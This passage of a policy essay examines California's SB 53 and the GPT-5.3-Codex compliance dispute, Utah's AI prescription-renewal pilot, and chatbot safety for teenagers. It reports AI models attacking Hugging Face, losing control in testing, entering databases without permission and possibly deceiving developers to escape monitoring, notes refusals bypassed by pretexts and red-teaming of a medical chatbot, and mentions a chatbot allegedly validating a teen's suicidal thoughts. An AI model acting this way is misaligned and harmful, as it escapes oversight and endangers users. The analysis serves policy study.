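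Hiscott's most useful point is the distinction between rules on process, such as a duty to document risks, and rules on substance, which limit what a company may produce. Uncertainty about a danger is a reason both to hesitate over a ban and to collect more information. SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule. A legislator could have rejected its restriction on releases as premature and still supported its audits, because an auditor does not need to know how dangerous a model is to check whether the company ran the tests it promised.

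An auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests and reported them honestly, but testing is too immature for an auditor to confirm that a model that passed was safe. There were also few qualified auditors, so the California Assembly committee wanted to delay the audits in SB 53 until 2030. The shortage is a better reason to delay the audits than to drop them.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

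After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the group's principles, "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 to match them. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the amendments turned the bill into a transparency requirement for the largest companies. The California Assembly recorded that two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill that summer.

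| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Written protocol, published with redactions | Written framework, published with redactions |
| Release of a model | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, if the developer publishes a report on the model |
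| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first fine could have reached $10 million, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

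SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers, a measure it shares with SB 1047. Large developers must regularly send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The office also receives the incident reports. The attorney general can sue over violations.

From the documents alone, officials can check whether a developer has published a framework, whether the framework covers the required topics, and whether a report came out with each new model. They can't tell whether the developer ran its tests well, whether its safeguards work, or whether it left out an incident. The law requires a developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks and then to do what it said, but doesn't prescribe how good the framework must be.

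*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

Companies can also choose which promises become binding. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the findings of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its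 compliance framework would probably pass the company, because the framework is easy to satisfy. According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball defends SB 53's light touch on the grounds that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to know what the best standards would be.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first prominent accusation under the law came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent and the first model it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model rated High could remove the obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three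 of the company's hacking evaluations, so OpenAI could not rule it out and took precautions.

Those precautions mainly guarded against misuse by customers. The dispute concerns safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that a High rating in cybersecurity also required these safeguards, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If both claims are true, OpenAI broke its own framework, and SB 53 makes that illegal.

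OpenAI denied violating the law, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

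Whether OpenAI complied therefore depends first on what the framework meant. If a High rating alone was enough, OpenAI's report is evidence that it did not comply. The company monitored internal use of the model only by reviewing activity afterwards, and it conceded that this did not prevent harm well enough to meet the standard of a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, well before the dispute, gives both sides some support. It lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but adds "probably". The Midas Project's interpretation was evidently a natural one, though a careful reader still had some doubt. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

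Even under OpenAI's interpretation, someone has to establish how autonomous the model was. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it listed long-range autonomy as a research category and said it was still developing evaluations for it. Ten months later, it had no robust test or threshold and relied on stand-ins such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands.

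Other public evidence about the model's autonomy is suggestive but inconclusive. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, had early access and saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis, but its experts were working with the model, so this doesn't show what the model could do alone. METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours and 40 minutes. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* reports that figure alongside a 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as GPT-5.3-Codex. Without a threshold, nobody can say which of these counts as long-range.

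OpenAI also treated the two uncertainties differently. It applied misuse safeguards because it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, but it went without the disputed misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy. Had it applied the first standard to autonomy, the lack of a good test would have been a reason for more safeguards. Its choice is still defensible, since precautions are costly and long-range autonomy may have seemed less likely.

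Even a company acting in good faith has an incentive to reach the convenient conclusion. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

To settle the matter, an outsider would need to see how widely OpenAI's staff used the model before release, the full results of the indirect tests, what the Safety Advisory Group considered, and any drafts that show what the disputed clause meant when OpenAI wrote it. The company published none of this in enough detail. An auditor with access could have resolved the first three points, and a court might have to decide what the clause meant. The Midas Project had reasonable grounds for its complaint, but neither the complaint nor OpenAI's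 statement that it was "confident" of its compliance established whether a violation had occurred.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The state has since taken OpenAI to court over a different event, an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### A second accusation, and a subpoena

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. The company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no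 tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

This accusation is much easier to check, because anyone can look for a tier in a published document. A missing tier doesn't prove that OpenAI never assigned one internally, but the public can't see whether the company kept its promise. The omission matters most for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of it, according to the Midas Project.

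California's attorney general can demand documents that the public cannot see. In late September, his office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 15 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

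These allegations come from one side, but if they are accurate, even a regulator with legal powers had trouble learning what had happened inside the company. The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, which are both far older than SB 53.

### The law's first year

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but by the time of the suit it had changed its position. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also hinder competitors. Improving safety and hindering competitors are both possible motives, but neither affects whether the monitoring would work.

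In their November study for Carnegie, Ziosi and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step. They write that dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. They see the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

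They also say that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess developers, and that it must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. It also has to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Officials still face basic choices about which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The aim of the law is to "trust but verify," but in its first year the state could not yet do much of the verifying.

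The people who wrote the study know the subject well, but some of them are closely involved in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, has since joined Anthropic, and another author now works for the Office of Emergency Services. Ball, who was on the study's advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. The study discloses these moves.

SB 53's incident reporting has a gap, because an attack that damages only computers may not count as a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, says it is unclear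 whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face attack, met the threshold. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

### The ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, to fill these gaps. Developers would have to report critical incidents, including losses of control like those of the past summer, within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including ones to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

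The largest change would have the state assign evaluators to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. SB 1047 would have let each developer hire its own auditor for a yearly review, whereas an embedded evaluator would work for the state and could watch decisions as the company made them. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, the evaluator might see how widely staff were using a model and which autonomy tests it had undergone before the company released it. Even with this access, the evaluator would need a clear standard to apply, and the threshold for long-range autonomy is still missing. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a separate pair of laws, signed in September, starts to regulate who may audit AI companies in California.

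*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the bill, describes it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The bill would also lower the size threshold for covered models to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects its authors to fix technical problems. The attorney general, who would gain stronger powers to enforce the law, is one of its sponsors, and some OpenAI employees have publicly supported it.

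AB 1 is at the start of the legislative process, and SB 53 lost its audit requirement at a later stage. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override state laws on AI model development for three years, which could block AB 1's testing rules even if California enacts them.

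## Utah: an AI system allowed to renew prescriptions

In Utah, a company asked a regulator to set aside rules already in force, whereas companies in California had asked legislators to soften bills. Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator suspends some rules for a limited, supervised trial. The legislature created it in 2024 so that the state could test AI products and report back. On 6 January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use its AI system to renew prescriptions for Utah residents, a decision that normally only licensed professionals may make.

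Doctronic had supported its application with a study in which the system's treatment plans matched clinicians' plans in 99.2% of cases. The data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), and the department later cited the figure.

### What the state suspended

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The state's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce:

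- the rules against unlicensed practice, when the AI authorises a renewal
- parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to create medical records and make them available to patients
- the rules on professional conduct for clinicians who are named as the prescriber on the AI's renewals but have no direct contact with the patient

Other laws still apply, and injured patients can still sue. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing, so it needed an extension to continue beyond October 2026. Either side can end it at any time.

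Utah can't waive federal law, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) pointed out to the state that several legal scholars argue such a system is probably a medical device that the agency should review.

To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a database of dispensed medicines, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy. Otherwise it must refer the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Doctronic may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

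The original list had 192 drugs and excluded controlled substances such as opioids. Many of the drugs, such as vitamin E and allergy tablets, carry little risk, but the list also included antidepressants, blood thinners and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

### How physician review shrinks

| Phase | Patients | Renewals a physician reviews | Timing of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | All | Before the pharmacy gets the renewal |
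| 2 | Next 1,000 | All | Afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% each month | Afterwards |

In the third phase, if the AI mistakenly renews a prescription without referring it to a physician, the renewal has at most about a one in ten chance of being sampled, and the patient may have taken the drug by then.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase differently, with physicians checking only a 10% sample. The agreement lets the director of the state's AI office amend the safety plan in writing, so the plan may have changed. If it has, the pilot would lose most of its evidence on how the AI performs when nobody approves its decisions in advance.

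Even the full plan would produce little evidence about rare errors. If physicians found no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%, by the 3/n rule. If they found none after 1,250 patients, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or about one patient in 400.

The agreement lists measures to track, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing thresholds for them. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, does set thresholds. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

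### The study behind the 99% figure

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) analysed 500 consecutive urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first chatted with Doctronic, which wrote a note with possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then received the note, saw the patient by video and wrote a separate note. An OpenAI language model compared the two notes and judged the treatment plans compatible in 496 cases, or 99.2%. The leading diagnoses matched in 81%.

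A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. Wilson's formula suits proportions close to 100%. If p is the observed agreement (0.992), n the number of visits (500) and z the value for 95% confidence (1.96), the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 98.0% to 99.7%, close to the paper's interval of 98.1% to 99.8%. In similar visits, the same comparison would probably find 3 to 20 mismatched plans per thousand.

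The interval does not account for flaws in the comparison. The clinicians had Doctronic's note before they saw the patient, which may have made them more likely to agree with its plan. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a test with clinicians who haven't seen the note.

The language model could also grade leniently. In one published example, Doctronic assessed a woman's sore throat as probably viral and suggested an antibiotic only if a test confirmed strep. The clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat the patient for it too. The language model recorded the two plans as matching. Across all 500 visits, it gave the pairs of notes an average similarity score of only 6.1 out of 10.

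A physician reviewed 97 pairs of notes that the model had classified as having different leading diagnoses. (The reported 81% match rate implies 95 such pairs.) The physician preferred Doctronic's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine. In 36 the diagnoses were actually the same, and in 17 the physician could not choose. This is encouraging for Doctronic, but the physician could easily tell which notes the AI had written.

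All eight authors own shares in Doctronic, and two of them, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, founded it. The main text names no outside funder. The paper states its main limitation, that "the findings show agreement, not accuracy". Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test* nonetheless describes the system as diagnosing and treating patients "with accuracy matching that of experienced human physicians".

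The claim changed again when the state repeated it. According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), the Department of Commerce had said that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. But the study compared whole treatment plans and did not test renewals. The most common conditions in the study were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. Renewing a prescription for blood-pressure tablets carries different risks, because the patient may be overdue for a blood test, be on a dose that no longer suits them or be asking for a drug that another doctor has stopped.

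Even a 99% agreement rate on renewals would not show that the AI is safe. If physicians would approve 95% of requests, a program that approved every request would agree with them 95% of the time and miss every patient who needed a doctor. A regulator needs to know how often the AI approves a renewal that a careful physician would refuse, and what happens to those patients. The 99% figure is decent evidence that Doctronic can draft a plausible urgent-care plan, but hardly any evidence that it can safely renew prescriptions without a physician.

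### Mindgard's test of the public chatbot

Mindgard, a security firm, tested Doctronic's public chatbot and reported that a hostile user could manipulate it into producing unsafe medical output. Doctronic replied that the Utah pilot differs from the product Mindgard tested. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when people worry about such flaws.

Doctronic's reply is plausible because the pilot has identity checks, a fixed list of drugs, a prescription database and, for now, a physician who approves every renewal. A user who tricks the public chatbot faces none of these safeguards. About three months into the pilot, a status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledged an outside red-teaming report, without naming the firm, and concluded that the pilot's safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood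 of harm to typical users".

To settle the point, independent testers would have to attack the renewal system itself, with its other checks running but no physician approving the prescriptions, and count how many improper requests reached a simulated pharmacy. Doctronic would also need to disclose which parts the two products share.

Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told colleagues that the AI is only as good as the information patients give it, and that some patients leave things out by accident. Testing only with hostile users would miss the problems these omissions can cause.

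### The licensing board's letter

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. Without this step, they warned, patients might stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". The letter gave an expert judgement about a risk that nobody had yet measured, and it reported no injured patients and no data on Doctronic's performance.

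The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. They also objected that the board should have approved its letter in a public meeting. At a public meeting on 21 May, the nine board members present ratified the letter unanimously, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Two of them had not originally signed it.

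The officials said they were continuing the pilot mainly because a physician still reviewed every renewal, so it was "already operating safely at the standard of care". This is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it does not address the board's underlying concern about renewals without a physician. The officials promised that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to phase two, but the agreement gives no figure for what counts as consistent safety.

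The two sides also disagreed about who should judge the pilot. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that five AI specialists oversee it and none is a doctor. The state can consult doctors without giving them a vote, and the licensing board is only advisory. Officials invited the board to review the pilot's data and help assess future proposals, and the two sides later set up a joint working group.

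### The memorandum on health records

Critics had also objected that Doctronic could renew prescriptions without a patient's full medical record. Surescripts data can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but a full record may contain kidney tests, a new diagnosis or a note that a doctor stopped the drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the record or a free video appointment, encourage patients to accept one of these, or leave the pilot unchanged. It recommended encouraging patients and having Doctronic record why any declined.

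The state argued that ordinary care often falls short of the stricter standard. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, based on their own records. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and covering clinicians may approve a queue of requests with little individual review. An estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so the stricter standard could exclude many of the people the pilot is supposed to help.

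The memorandum concedes that the comparison is not a complete defence. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Incomplete information matters most in long-term care, which is what the pilot covers.

The state's reasoning about the drug list is weaker. It argued that full records would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum, it asked for current laboratory results before Doctronic renews certain blood thinners and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It also gave metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as an example of a drug for which kidney tests are relevant.

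The memorandum proposed taking flecainide off the list and requiring patients on three of the blood thinners to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days. It also proposed that Doctronic delete a clause in its terms of service stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and stop applying a damages cap that could be as low as $200. These terms could have undercut the agreement's assurance that injured patients kept their right to sue. *Healthcare AI*, a later State of Utah presentation to the licensing board, listed the removal of one drug, clearer liability terms and better requirements for health records among the improvements to the pilot.

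### Physicians' objections and the case for access

National medical groups shared the board's concern. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The American College of Physicians wrote in June that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. It added that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the tool is safe to use independently. Physicians' groups have a professional interest in reserving prescribing for their members, but the point about agreement rates is sound.

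Supporters reply that the current system also harms people. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal. In Medical Economics (2026), one supporter described a patient who runs out of blood-pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Pavelle and Oskowitz wrote that "the status quo is the biggest risk" and that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed.

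It is right to compare Doctronic with existing care, since a renewal system can make mistakes and still leave patients better off. But Doctronic could not prevent all the deaths in the toll, because people also stop taking drugs over cost or side effects. Pavelle attributes only about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, and even that share includes patients who can't afford their medicine. The AI can help only patients who would have taken the drug but couldn't get a timely renewal. Nobody has shown how many such patients Utah has, or how many of them would use Doctronic.

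### What the pilot has found so far

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of all the recommended renewals.

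The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician saw only the disagreements. Nobody checked whether a second physician would have rejected any of the renewals that the first had approved. The state reported elsewhere that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another, so some of the 9% is probably ordinary disagreement between doctors. That explanation is less likely for the remaining 3%, where neither physician thought the AI had gathered enough information to renew. In phase three, such renewals could go straight to the pharmacy.

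Neither figure would meet Legion's first pass mark of more than 98%, although the two agreements may count agreement differently.

The AI also erred by being too cautious. Physicians considered 31% of its referrals unnecessary, equal to about 9% of all requests. State officials welcomed this caution in a new system. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the AI to approve more requests. That might improve access, but it would change the system the physicians tested, so the earlier agreement rates might no longer apply.

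After about three months, the state had received no report of a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. But a physician had approved every renewal, so these results can't show what would have happened without that approval. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left measuring most of them for later phases.

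Doctronic's own physicians supplied the agreement data. The state has since started an independent evaluation, but the figures published in May came from the company. In August the pilot was still in its first phase.

### The sandbox as a source of evidence

The pilot's physicians judged real renewal requests, so it has already produced evidence about renewals that the 2025 study could not have obtained by testing the system on sinusitis. The agreement requires monthly reports, and the state published results that included the disagreements. Officials also made changes in response to criticism.

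The design could still be much better. Independent physicians could decide each case from the full medical record before seeing the AI's answer, which would reduce the pressure to agree with it. The state could set a maximum rate of unsafe approvals before each phase. It could also follow patients who renew through Doctronic and similar patients who use ordinary channels, and compare missed doses, side effects and hospital visits. A randomised trial would give stronger evidence, because patients who choose an AI service may differ from those who don't. In its presentation to the board, the state listed evidence from structured trials as one possible basis for long-term regulation.

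Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, wrote one of the main academic commentaries on the pilot, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026). According to Stanford's summary of the commentary, the pilot has meaningful safeguards. Mello, who also sits on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, considers most of the drugs low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She worries more that approving one narrow use will quickly lead to much wider use.

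The programme is already growing, and the state has asked the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. According to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), by October 2026 Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

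## Chatbots and children: promised protections and outside tests

In Utah, a physician approved every prescription that the AI renewed. Teenagers often talk to chatbots with no adult present, so they depend much more on the product's safeguards. In 2025, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking help from his family, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). OpenAI has since made many statements to lawmakers and the public about how it protects minors and people in distress.

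### What OpenAI promises

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter defaults on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. The company places users in it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Parents can manage key settings and receive notifications in high-risk situations.

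Ten days later Ann O'Leary, a vice president at OpenAI, described these protections in a letter to Governor Newsom supporting a new chatbot bill. Most of the letter, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), concerns rules and features. For example, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's published rules for users under 18 prohibit romantic engagement and encouragement of emotional dependence. Outsiders can check that these rules exist, but not how often the model breaks them.

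The letter also gives no error rate for age estimation. If the system missed one in ten teenagers who claimed to be adults, those teenagers would get the adult version. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) lists age prediction among the product's remaining limits.

O'Leary added that nearly nine in ten of ChatGPT's teenage users study, look things up, practise skills or get work done with it in any given week. This figure describes use and is little evidence of safety, because it also includes students who ask for help with algebra and confide in the chatbot in the same week.

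### The published reductions in harmful replies

OpenAI published its most detailed figures on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. They concern an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, and cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI counts a reply as undesired if it doesn't fully meet the company's own guidelines.

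| Result | Who graded | Sample | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–80% fewer undesired replies in real use | Not stated | Not stated | GPT-5 of August 2025 |
| 39–52% fewer undesired replies to hard prompts | Psychiatrists and psychologists working with OpenAI | About 1,800 replies | GPT-4o, an older model |
| 91–97% of replies acceptable, up from 27–77% | Automated graders | Over 1,000 hard conversations in each area | GPT-5 of August 2025 |
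| Over 95% "reliability" in long conversations | Not stated | Not stated | No earlier figure given |

OpenAI published these scores without the conversations behind them, so outsiders can't regrade the replies. None of the figures separates minors from adults.

The largest reductions are also relative, so their importance and the risk that remains depend on a starting rate that OpenAI didn't publish. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in ten of them used to get an undesired reply, a 65% reduction would lower that number from 150 to about 53. If the starting rate was one in a hundred, the number would fall from 15 to about five.

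The clinicians' grades are the best part of the evidence, because trained people judged the replies. But they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the clinicians approved half of the replies, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI calls the agreement "fair" but doesn't give the share of approved replies. The clinicians came from a group OpenAI had assembled, some of whose members wrote ideal replies for the company. OpenAI doesn't report whether the graders knew which model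 had written each reply.

The automated scores have a different weakness. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). That is a sensible way to find faults, but it exaggerates progress because the tests include the old model's known failures and may leave out new ones. The rise from 27% to 92% on mental health therefore doesn't measure how much safer ordinary conversations became. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use.

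### What outside testers found

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers repeatedly sent ChatGPT's underlying model 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. When the chatbot refused a request, the researchers could often get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend.

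The 1,200 replies provide less information than 1,200 independent replies would, because each prompt produced about 20 of them. If the correlation among replies to the same prompt was 0.5, the discount for families of similar prompts would reduce the sample to the equivalent of about 114 independent replies. That is still enough to show that failures on these prompts were common. The results do not show how often real teenagers would encounter such failures, because the group chose the prompts to expose them. The group's own researchers also decided what counted as harmful.

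In *The Illusion of AI Safety*, published in October 2025, the group gave 120 prompts to GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. It judged 52 of GPT-4o's replies harmful and 63 of GPT-5's. The difference is about nine percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 13 points if the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples. The test is therefore weak evidence that the newer model was worse, but it contradicts any suggestion that GPT-5 had solved the problem at launch.

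OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect the improvements it had made in early October. The objection is fair because the researchers had tested an earlier version. They had also used the interface for software developers, which lacks some of the consumer app's protections. But this means the test can neither confirm nor refute the reductions OpenAI announced two weeks later.

In a more carefully designed, peer-reviewed study in *Psychiatric Services*, McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians sort 30 hypothetical questions about suicide into five levels of risk. The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, for 9,000 replies in all, and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly.

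None of the three chatbots directly answered any question at the highest level of risk, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. The chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish among the intermediate levels. The result supports the companies' claim that they block the most obvious dangers, but it also shows a weakness where a user's intent is harder to judge.

The study has limits too. A direct answer isn't necessarily harmful, since a factual reply may be useful to a worried parent, and a refusal can leave someone without help. The researchers also asked isolated questions, and the companies have since replaced the models tested.

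### Why long conversations are harder to test

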